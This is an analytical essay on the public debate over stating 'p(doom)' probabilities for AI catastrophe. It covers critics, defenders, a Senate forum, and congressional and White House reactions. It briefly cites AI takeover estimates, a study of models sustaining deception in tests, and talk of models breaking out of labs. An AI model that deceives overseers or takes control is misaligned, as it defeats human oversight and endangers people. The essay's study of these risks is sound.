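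Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The first comment under the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a careful government should also want policies that work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer in a footnote, where they write that people who call for restrictions on freedom bear the burden of proof. That could justify leaving developers alone by default, but it doesn't support a confident prediction that restrictions would backfire. They promised an argument for that prediction in a later essay.

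Hickman adds that "negligible" is itself an estimate of likelihood, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes find numbers useful too. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimistic, which implies a ceiling of roughly 0.015%. They told the story to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways, and it does. But we know how far Khan's view is from theirs only because all three gave a figure.

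### What people hear when they hear "10%"

Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 because, they wrote, p(doom) was driving public debate and policy more than ever, while the estimates were no more rigorous than before. In a new preface, AI as Normal Technology explains that they want listeners, especially policymakers, to realise that no validated model or method produced these numbers. They don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. They also aren't asking AI safety advocates to stop giving probabilities, and doubt they could persuade them to. They favour quantitative forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that collects experts' predictions about AI.

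Jake Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, wants people to stop stating these probabilities in public. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so implies having expertise and evidence. He says most non-technical people, journalists included, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but Gold sees nothing comparable for AI extinction. He points out that Hubinger left college in 2019, and that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience.

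The point about age is the weakest part of this argument. Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and also gives a figure above 10%, but his long career doesn't give him a reference class. Gold's claim about implied evidence is harder to dismiss. Alexander would answer that giving a number doesn't imply such evidence, and that listeners should ask what the number is based on. That may work among people who are used to the convention, but someone who sees Hubinger's post in a news report can't ask him, and has mostly seen percentages that were based on counts.

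Shendruk describes p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign". In her view, the speaker's reputation takes the place of data, so people trust the source rather than the method. She claims that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, and quotes a warning from a large survey of AI researchers that such experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions it covered. That warning shows that experts are often wrong, but not that other people would forecast as well as they do. She also calls extinction talk a distraction from present harms, and cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including deepfake scams and a self-driving car that struck a child. The incidents are real, but counting them doesn't show that p(doom) leads people to neglect them.

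All these critics assume that a percentage makes a claim more believable. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a strong cognitive bias", and Gold and Shendruk treat it as obvious, but none of them cites an experiment that tested it on p(doom). The follow-up to the 2026 republication, AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, contains an example that points the other way, because numbers backed by real evidence had little effect on government budgets. The article argues that warnings of AI extinction are sincere but wrong, and that they harm the wider cause of AI safety. It credits the effective altruism movement, which supplies many of the people who worry about AI, with championing preparation against pandemics. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put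 the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments paid little attention before Covid and have funded only a fraction of the need since. Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who reward spending on relief more than on preparation.

Other criticisms don't depend on whether people believe the figure. On 13 September the software engineer Bryan Cantrill published the essay "The contagion of fear", which Gold recommends as a response to how irresponsible it is for technologists to spread fear this way. That criticism would apply equally to a frightening statement without a number, such as Coxon's thread. Gold doesn't object to warnings as long as they explain how things could go wrong.

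The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times on 23 September, asked what p(doom) estimates are for. He says people make predictions to start a conversation, to get attention, to build a reputation and sometimes to make better decisions. He is sceptical of p(doom) but not of every attempt to measure AI risk. He describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes, beginning with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. We can observe smaller disasters, so people could check some of the forecasts and perhaps learn about the larger risks. For what it's worth, Harford adds, these forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

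But even an accurate forecast can address the wrong question. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s but forgot to ask what kind of machine would supply it, which turned out to include laptops and games consoles. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) estimates helps people start a serious conversation about AI or avoid one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental collapse, recommends tracing the pathways to a catastrophe and checking the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. Hubinger's post gives readers very little to examine in that way. The one statement others could look into is that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he could have made it without the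 10%.

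## The view that the shorthand puts people off

Some people who fear AI worry that the expression p(doom) makes listeners dismiss them, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the public will take it too seriously. Isaac King, who wants to slow AI development "before it kills us all", posted *Stop talking about p(doom)* on LessWrong on 2 January 2024. He thinks people trying to reduce the risk should drop the term entirely, though he labelled the post "complete speculation", informed somewhat by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

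In 2026 another writer on LessWrong called p(doom) "a dumb meme". The writer is probably Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who makes several of the same points in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, an episode of Liron Shapira's internet show Doom Debates.

### Which doom?

King lists four things that people can mean by p(doom): the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence, or shortly after somebody builds superintelligence. He says there are about ten more meanings. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI ever kills us, and other people include nuclear war and climate change in their estimates.

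These questions can have very different answers. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that anybody builds superintelligence in the next ten years, and an 80% chance that it kills us soon afterwards if they do. Her p(doom) is 80% if the question assumes superintelligence is built, and about 8% if it asks about the next ten years or so. A listener who compares her 8% with somebody else's 80% might start an argument about how hard superintelligence is to control, even though the two people who gave those numbers may agree on that.

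One of King's readers described a worse misunderstanding. Alice and Bob both think AI will probably take power away from people without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom and puts its probability at 90%. Bob counts only extinction as doom, puts its probability at 5%, and says building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks a loss of power is unlikely, when they actually disagree about whether to accept that loss.

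The 2026 critic has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but put their p(doom) at about zero, because they expect the AI to keep a few thousand people alive for science.

Several readers replied that ordinary language is no clearer. One said that "I'm worried about AI risk" is at least as vague as "50%", and that 50% is alarming whatever it refers to. The critic answered that vagueness is fine when people notice it, but that they treat "40%" as a clear statement and don't ask what it means. Another reader suggested defining the term, since people in conversation are rarely limited to a bare number. That works well when two people are talking, but it helps newspaper readers much less, because even when a speaker gives a deadline, as Hubinger did, some of the people who repeat the figure will change the deadline or leave it out.

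### Christiano's several answers

Paul Christiano, who gave separate probabilities for mass death and for a ruined future in 2023, did so partly because he had quoted some numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduces the full set. Each figure could produce its own headline:

| Christiano's figure | Event | Headline it would support |
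|---|---|---|
| 15% | Humans build AI systems that take over | "One-in-seven chance that our AI seizes control" |
| 22% | AI takes over, including later AI that AI systems build (15% + 7%) | "AI takeover risk put at 22%" |
| 11% | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | "One-in-nine chance that an AI takeover kills most people" |
| 20% | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, through a takeover (11%) or otherwise, such as in a war (9%) | "One-in-five chance of mass death after powerful AI" |
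| 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI (22% + 9% + 15%) | "Nearly even odds that humanity ruins its future" |

The sums are correct. The last 15% covers other ways things could go wrong during rapid technological change, such as a permanent dystopia. Its match with the 15% in the first row is a coincidence.

None of these figures is the probability of human extinction, which is what many people take p(doom) to mean. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half. His 46% also includes roughly 26 percentage points for futures in which most people survive at least the first ten years. A headline that gave 46% as the chance that AI kills us would therefore more than double his estimate of mass death. The remaining 54% is not all for good futures, because it includes any that are bad but reversible. One of Young's readers imagined such a future, in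 which an immortal dictator rules for a thousand years and then mellows.

People close to the field had already lost track of which question Christiano was answering. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed him at 10–20%, between machine learning researchers at 5–10% and Yudkowsky at over 90%. After Christiano published his full set of estimates, a reader whose own figure for a ruined future was 80–90% wrote that they had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, so the two disagreed less than the reader had believed.

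Christiano also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, so his estimates can vary almost as much with his mood as with the choice of event. He said only his 15% estimate for a takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate. Someone looking for a striking headline would probably choose the 46%, which he had thought about only in passing.

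### Counting the same opinion twice

Even when everyone means the same event, combining their estimates can distort the result. The 2026 critic imagines people guessing the number of beans in a jar. The first person writes 1,000. The second, a famous expert, is about to write 5,000 but sees the first guess and settles on 3,000. This may well improve his own guess, but the average of the two written guesses is now 2,000 instead of 3,000, because the first person's opinion is counted twice.

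Geoffrey Hinton's lower estimate already allows for the views of his less worried colleagues, so a journalist who averages it with their estimates gives their opinions extra weight.

On Doom Debates, Harms said that people who want to learn from him should ask how much his evidence should change their own estimates. The 2026 critic illustrates this with a pessimist called Gloomer, who starts at odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising safety technique, which cuts his odds by a factor of 11, to 9 to 1. The evidence is reassuring, but his new p(doom) of 90% still sounds terrifying. A listener who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and accepted the same evidence should move to 1 to 99, or 1%. If she heard only "90%", she would probably become more worried.

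A reader who had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament objected that people can adjust an estimate without copying others. He also adjusts his by looking at historical comparisons, such as the first governments that tried to train a standing army without suffering a coup. The critic accepted this correction. Another reader pointed out that "I'm worried about climate change" can also lead people to count opinions twice. Double counting is therefore a good reason to ask people for their evidence, but a weak objection to p(doom) in particular. It also matters much more to someone combining expert estimates than to someone hearing a single one on the news.

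### Forecasting our own decisions

The 2026 critic argues that p(doom) sounds fatalistic because it treats people as spectators of something they control. The critic's example is the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next minute. Somebody watching you could estimate it, but you can decide whether to say it. Harms made the same complaint on Doom Debates, saying that probability is the wrong tool for "a situation where we have power".

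Stating a forecast can also change the outcome. If a man tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of divorce in the next five years, she may reasonably wonder how committed he is. She might reply that she now puts the chance at 14%, which would worry him. Similarly, a political leader who predicts that rival countries won't slow down AI development is telling them not to expect cooperation.

A low number can mislead people too. The critic has met people whose p(doom) is low because they trust humanity to see the danger and stop in time. Listeners who hear only the number may conclude that there is no need to stop. Sundar Pichai's optimism has the same weakness because it depends on people rallying as the danger grows.

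When Shapira pressed him, Harms put the chance of doom at 80–95% if humanity continues AI development without a pause. Shapira gave 50% and explained that he had already averaged over futures with and without a pause. The two answers could come from identical beliefs. Someone who puts the risk at 90% without a pause and 10% with one, and thinks a pause is as likely as not, would give 50% overall. Christiano's figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent a takeover. Asked about a world without such efforts, he raised his estimate from 15% to about 50%, though he doubted that the idea of such a world was fully coherent.

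One reader replied that his estimate already includes what he expects to do, and that his best and worst choices would change the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. Another compared p(doom) to asking whether a country will win a war, and said nobody thinks that question is meaningless even though the answer depends on what people do. A third said the captain of a school football team playing professionals should expect to lose and still try hard to win. He conceded that most people confuse forecasting with giving up, so talking about forecasts may be bad public messaging.

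These replies are convincing when applied to ordinary citizens, who have little influence over the outcome, but less so when applied to some of the people whose numbers get the most attention. Dario Amodei's 25% is partly a forecast of his own decisions as head of Anthropic, so it is reasonable to ask him what he could do to lower it.

Nobody in these discussions showed that hearing a p(doom) makes people give up. One forecaster said that the rise in their own estimate from 70% to 80% had made them think harder about whether they were doing the most useful work. This is only one person's account, and a newcomer might react differently from someone who already works on the problem.

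### Jokes about everyone dying

"Doom" is a slightly comic word, and p(doom) is catchy enough to be a conversation starter. One reader of the 2026 essay thought this catchiness was the worst thing about the term. He asked how people would react to a catchy abbreviation for the chance that some ethnic group will be sent to the gas chambers in the next three years.

The joking is partly a way of showing that you belong. King recalls a Twitter post claiming that people whose p(doom) was too low could now be refused entry to the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". Shapira calls "What's your P(Doom)?" the staple question of his show, Doom Debates. When Harms gave his as 80–95%, Shapira answered "That's cool." He was accepting the range, but a newcomer might find that a strange reply to someone who thinks everyone watching will probably die.

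The reader who brought up gas chambers also gave the best argument for continuing to ask people for their p(doom). He wrote that many AI safety researchers are cheerful and seem fairly optimistic in conversation, but some of them think we will probably all die. If you ask them how high the risk is, they say "high", which a climate scientist would also say about climate change. Asking for their p(doom) usually gets the real answer, even from people who, like Amodei, begin by complaining about the term.

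The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended p(doom) to the 2026 critic, saying it is catchy enough to get people thinking about a risk they would otherwise ignore. Shapira values it as a quick way to find out roughly where a guest stands. The critic accepted that p(doom) was better than silence but thought people could find something better.

Dropping the word would remove only some of the flippancy. Hubinger didn't use it in his September 2026 post, but some writers still found the post's cheerful tone grotesque.

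### Whether ordinary listeners mind

King's main argument about persuasion is that most people find explicit probabilities odd. He thinks listeners who hear an odd claim expressed in an odd way will connect the two and reject both. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed, writing that to normal people p(doom) looks "weird, off-putting, pretentious, and depressing". Most of them have never taken a statistics course and don't know what the P and the brackets mean.

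King accepts subjective probabilities and has written a separate explanation of how they work, but he objects to using the end of the world as people's introduction to them. He would rather give a general audience plain warnings. He points out that campaigners convinced the public about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without centring the discussion on probabilities. These examples give his view some support, but those campaigners had other advantages. For example, people had seen photographs of Hiroshima, so nobody had to persuade them that nuclear weapons could destroy a city.

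Plain warnings have problems too. A reader told King that if you say AI is risky, people reply that every technology is risky and we are still here, which is hard to answer without mentioning probabilities. King replied that the speaker is then free to discuss them, because the other person has raised the subject. His advice is therefore more modest than his title, since he would still use probabilities with the public but wouldn't open with them.

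Another reader said that early arguments about existential risk had put people off by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives, which felt like "mathematical blackmail". Telling people that the probability wasn't tiny had helped. Somebody answered that "bad things are likely" would reach an average person better than "bad things are 50% likely". That may be true for a researcher who thinks the risk is 50%, but one who thinks it is 10% can't honestly call it likely.

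King also fears that the shorthand marks its users as a tribe. Opponents can call them all "doomers" and dismiss the whole group if one member makes a bad argument. Harms seems to feel this pressure, since he told Shapira that he was not a doomer and his institute was not a doomer organisation. A reader objected that believing AI may kill everyone marks people out far more than any abbreviation does. King answered that people often react more to labels than to ideas, and gave himself as an example. He shares the effective altruism movement's worry about AI, but doesn't call himself an effective altruist because he associates the movement with atheism.

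King's evidence comes mostly from arguments with effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. They often tell him that p(doom) is a made-up number. But they have a reason to attack any argument for slowing down, and might have objected to a warning in plain words too. Their reaction is weak evidence of how a voter with no position on AI would respond. King and one reader differ on how these arguments affect the people watching, though neither had asked any of them. The reader suggested that they may quietly change their minds, while King expects them to hear unearned confidence and stop listening.

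At least one anecdote points the other way. In *Ryan Meservey's Shortform*, Meservey, a tax lawyer new to the subject, describes asking a stranger for his p(doom) during a chat. The stranger turned out to be Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers. Dean didn't seem to find the question odd, and answered "very low" without giving a number. Meservey offered the story as a sign of how far LessWrong's ideas had spread, but since he posts on LessWrong himself, he is not quite the ordinary listener King has in mind.

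## The view that stating a number is honest and useful

Jeff Dean called his p(doom) "very low", which could have meant 5% or one in a million. People who defend asking for p(doom) think the difference matters, and that asking for a number is one of the quickest ways for an outsider to find out how worried an AI researcher is.

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong essay by someone who puts the risk at about 80%, recommends an honest answer when a member of the public asks how likely AI is to kill everyone. Most people have never heard the arguments and don't know how worried people in the field are, and the obvious next question after hearing a number is "why?" Someone who hears that Geoffrey Hinton regrets his life's work, and thinks it more likely than not to kill everyone, may want to know his reasons. The essay finds the number of little use between two people who already know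 the arguments. They would learn more by discussing how the world might survive, or how likely one event is if another happens first.

The writer admits to being "widely uncalibrated" on such questions and doesn't much care whether anyone's figure is accurate. By treating a p(doom) as a reason to ask for evidence, not as evidence, the writer concedes most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the numbers. This approach works best in conversation, where the listener can ask for the evidence. Newspaper readers usually can't, and those who see only Hinton's higher figure may feel misled when they later find that he also gives 10% to 20%.

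The essay also recommends asking the question of people who build AI at the leading companies. If they answer below 1%, the writer assumes they probably don't know the arguments, or are "maybe dumb in some ways", and may explain the situation to them. If they answer 80%, the conversation can move on to what someone in their job should do. This saves time if the writer is right about the danger. But Narayanan and Kapoor know the arguments well and reject them, so a low answer is weak evidence of ignorance. People who realise that only a high answer counts as informed also have a reason to raise theirs. The writer partly sees this problem and worries that people may keep unpopular beliefs to themselves once they see which ones are accepted. For this and other reasons, the essay doesn't recommend spreading the term to people who haven't heard it.

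### One bit of information

Liron Shapira is more enthusiastic. Replying to the 2026 critic who called p(doom) a dumb meme, he agreed that arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's estimate fell between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests on Doom Debates don't accept that range. Some get stuck on whether such a probability means anything, and others give a figure like 0.1%. He thinks the answer may provide only about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no, but he wants that information first.

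Shapira's producer used the question this way at Manifest 2026, a gathering of forecasters, rationalists and AI researchers. In the recording Shapira published, the producer polls the audience on P(Doom) for less than 90 seconds and spends most of the remaining 45 minutes on the claims where people stop agreeing that the risk is high, such as whether AI can go far beyond human intelligence.

Shapira also thinks people's policy views often follow from their estimates. His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against building superintelligence, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI. Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. Shapira says the debate became much clearer once they had given these numbers, and that the gap is a good explanation for their policy disagreement.

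If a pause in AI development halved the risk, whatever its size, it would remove at least 45 percentage points on Tegmark's estimate and less than 0.05 on Ball's, a difference of more than 900 times. For two people with estimates of 10% and 90%, the reductions would differ only by a factor of nine, and both people might think the pause worthwhile.

But one debate can't show that the estimates came first. A person who dislikes regulation may be slow to believe in a danger that would justify it, and a campaigner may have the opposite bias. Shapira's question also identifies people who reject the danger better than it separates those whose estimates are above 10%. Dario Amodei gives 25% and runs a company that builds these systems, while others with similar estimates want everyone to stop, so Shapira still has to ask people who accept the danger what they would do about it.

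### Schumer's thirty-second question

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted the eighth of nine private forums on AI, this one about "doomsday scenarios". Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reports that he began by asking each of the seventeen participants to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence.

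Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that he didn't think much about the exact number. He considered the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) all "unacceptably high".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question. He told Miller that the threat was "a decision problem" and not a probability, because people choose the outcome, whereas a weather forecaster only predicts the weather. Max Harms objects to p(doom) for the same reason.

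Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave no number either. She put the risk at about the same level as other hypothetical, unproven dangers, and compared it to the risk of physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims. Her comparison makes it clear that she doesn't expect to die from AI, so a person can reveal roughly how worried they are without giving a percentage.

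Several participants said zero. According to Russell, they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest, such as those who worked for AI companies or invested in them. This is only Russell's recollection, and he had signed a letter that March calling for a pause in AI development. If he is right, Schumer learned something useful from the answers, though more about the participants than about AI.

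*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (Axios, 2023), published the same day, quotes a participant who called the scene "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely or people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't give his own figure. He also said that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected, which suggests that an official can come away somewhat reassured after asking experts for their p(doom).

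The numbers had no clear effect on what the senators said afterwards. Schumer promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" in his prepared opening remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), which did not include the question. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he called alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk" but mentioned no probability. Todd Young, a Republican co-host, told reporters that there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level" and that he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*.

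Schumer was also interested in the subject before anyone in the room gave a number. He had already devoted a forum to it, and his opening remarks cited the pause letter, which contains no probability. The episode shows that people were discussing p(doom) in the Senate, but it doesn't show that the numbers persuaded anyone there.

### Whether officials react to the number or the speaker

Officials can react to similar figures in opposite ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, offered her 15% as a sign of optimism. When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked Elon Musk on his podcast for the odds that AI destroys humanity, Musk said "10-20%", and Cruz recalls thinking "holy crap". This weakens the claim that outsiders can tell from a number how worried someone is, because Khan's listeners couldn't have inferred her optimism from the 15% alone.

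Cruz told the story on ABC's *The View* on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply. The figure was evidently memorable, since he had interviewed Musk the year before. But it was Coxon's thread, which contained no probability, that Cruz said had reminded him of it. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes him alongside three other members of Congress, who gave different reasons for acting:

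| Lawmaker | What they pointed to | Probability they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz | Coxon's thread and Musk's answer on the podcast | 10–20% |
| Representative Ted Lieu | Coxon's post, as "exhibit number 739" for his AI Kill Switch Bill | None |
| Representative Lori Trahan | Researchers resigning, models breaking out of laboratories, companies racing ahead | None |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | A poll on banning superintelligence | None |

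Journalists chose these short quotations, and the same lawmakers may have mentioned Hubinger's figure elsewhere. In Britain, Darren Jones did cite Hubinger's comments when he called for a treaty. But if the 10% figure had been what alarmed Congress, more of its members would probably have repeated it.

The warnings did alarm some members of Congress. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, described a broader reaction than the one to earlier warnings from company staff, with responses from lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the House Speaker for a special session on AI. But Congress was already working on AI. In July a bipartisan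 group of six House members had proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Reuters that a bill he was writing would address "catastrophic risks".

This evidence suggests that the speakers' standing had more effect than the number. That standing came mostly from their positions inside the companies, since Coxon was 27 and hardly famous. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a figure eight times Hubinger's minimum, but it caused no stir in Congress. Eminence helped once the figure was in the news. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable". People who had never heard of Hubinger could now rely on a Nobel laureate's word, though they still had no way to check the estimate.

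When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing the lead over China, which he put at about a year, as Mason (2026) reported in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. Four days later he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. He also compared it with the "Global Warming Scam" and named himself "the Hoax Buster", Outlook India reported in *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. He did not argue in any of these quoted remarks that 10% was too high, and he had no need to if he thought the speakers were lying.

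### Fear as a business strategy

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until 2026, had been attacking the speakers' motives for about a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means a company gets rules written to suit itself, such as safety requirements that a large firm can afford and a start-up cannot. Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

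The following month Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) summarised this as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires from the effective altruism movement. Fortune (2026) reported that he was still making the regulatory capture charge in August 2026, after leaving the job. "Doomer" is a convenient word for these accusations because it covers anyone who thinks the risk is high, whether they work for an AI company or want to shut it down.

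Some people also suspect that frightening statements are advertising, since saying a product could kill everyone implies that it is powerful. The timing gave them some reason for this suspicion. When Hubinger posted his estimate, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that some investors thought could reach $2 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale, and that week it called for mandatory national safety rules.

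Trump and Sacks can't both be right about what such rules would do. Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is correct, scaring the public into demanding those rules is a terrible business strategy. The companies' critics can also have convenient beliefs. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called the claim that AI safety is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for accelerationists.

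Coxon's best answer to the suspicion is that he gave up Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. That is good evidence of his sincerity, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave the 10% figure while still working at Anthropic, so Coxon's sacrifice is not evidence that Hubinger was sincere. But Hubinger also said in the same post that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which he would be unlikely to admit if he were promoting the company.

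People outside the companies gave similar warnings. Joe Benton, who used to lead a safety research team at Anthropic, told NBC that AI might progress "too fast for us to get our act together in time". Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, said, "There are no adults in the room." Both had moved to METR, a non-profit that measures whether AI systems could threaten society. Former employees may still have a financial interest through shares, but neither man was speaking for a company that sells AI.

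Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies. Senior staff know more about the technology but usually also own more shares, so the pattern could reflect either knowledge or financial interest. Russell's account of the Senate forum is harder to square with the view that financial interest inflates estimates, because there the people with money at stake said zero. If commercial interest can push estimates down as well as up, a listener can't tell which way someone's figure is biased from their employer alone.

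### Whether to keep a belief of 10% private

A researcher who believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone may fear sounding like a crank if she says so. The case for saying it is strongest when somebody asks her directly. She can answer, or openly decline, as some of Schumer's guests did. If she instead says that the risk is under control, she may protect her reputation, but she misleads the person who asked.

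She can also mislead people without saying anything false. A LessWrong reader described cheerful safety researchers whom outsiders take for optimists, and suggested that they don't volunteer their fears because they have already voiced them many times, don't want to sound like propagandists, or find the technical details more interesting. Even a rough number is much less ambiguous than calling the risk "high", which could mean anything from ordinary professional concern to expecting the end of the world.

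Withholding the belief protects her only while it stays private. If a leaked message or a departing colleague reveals it, people will ask what else she has kept from them. If she states an estimate she can't support, she mainly risks looking incompetent, and she can reduce that risk by admitting how rough the estimate is. If she hides her belief, she risks looking dishonest, which is probably harder to recover from because people would then have reason to doubt her later assurances. This comparison rests on judgement rather than measurement, but it favours answering.

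AI executives' estimates were hardly secret before Coxon's thread. Amodei had stated his 25% on stage a year earlier, and Musk had told a sitting senator 10% to 20%. Yet the thread's claim about what AI developers "earnestly believe" was part of what shocked readers, and many took it as the exposure of a secret. An executive can be frank with an interviewer and most of the public can still be unaware of what he thinks.

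Anthropic's leaders were accused of fear-mongering even though they spoke openly. But a person with a long public record can answer that charge better than someone whose opinion has just leaked. Shane Legg was discussing the odds of AI catastrophe in 2011, years before the current boom, so it is hard to claim that he invented the worry to promote a chatbot.

Honesty doesn't require people to give a number more precise than their belief. If someone's estimate shifts from day to day, as Paul Christiano's does, a single figure would make the opinion sound firmer than it is. Bourgon said "double digits" and admitted that he rarely thinks about the exact value, which is probably closer to what most people in the field could honestly say.

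A candid speaker would also explain what the estimate depends on. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives humanity about a 20% chance of survival, mostly because the US government might stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. A voter who hears only that the chance of doom is 80% doesn't learn that it depends on government policy, which she could influence.

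## Proposals to express the uncertainty in another form

A listener who hears "25%" can't tell whether the speaker has strong evidence or is mostly guessing. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability is the wrong tool for a question people know so little about. He wants experts to also report two other quantities, called Belief and Plausibility. Some people would instead keep the percentage and add the details that p(doom) leaves out, and others would drop the percentage altogether.

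### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, but you don't know what is on the other three.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars. Belief, the strength of the evidence for something, is 1/6, because you can vouch for a star on only one of the six faces. Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against something, is 4/6, because all three hidden faces could also have stars. Belief and Plausibility differ only because you haven't seen half of the die. If you had seen every face, all three numbers would be the same.

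Glenn Shafer published a book on the mathematics in 1976. It treats missing evidence differently than ordinary probability does. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable says that Colonel Mustard is the murderer. That gives you 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

Risk analysts separate randomness, such as which face of a die comes up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Lohn thinks that probability handles randomness well but that ignorance dominates any estimate of AI catastrophe. Researchers can measure how often a model keeps up a deception in a test (85% of the time in one study), but they still don't know when a model would deceive people in real use or how society would respond.

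### Two experts who both say 25%

Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. The probability is C/(C + N), so it doesn't depend on how large the ignorance is. Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons:

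| | First expert: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | Second expert: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 25% |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to have examined every possible outcome and found that one in four is a catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence, and the little she has is three to one against a catastrophe.

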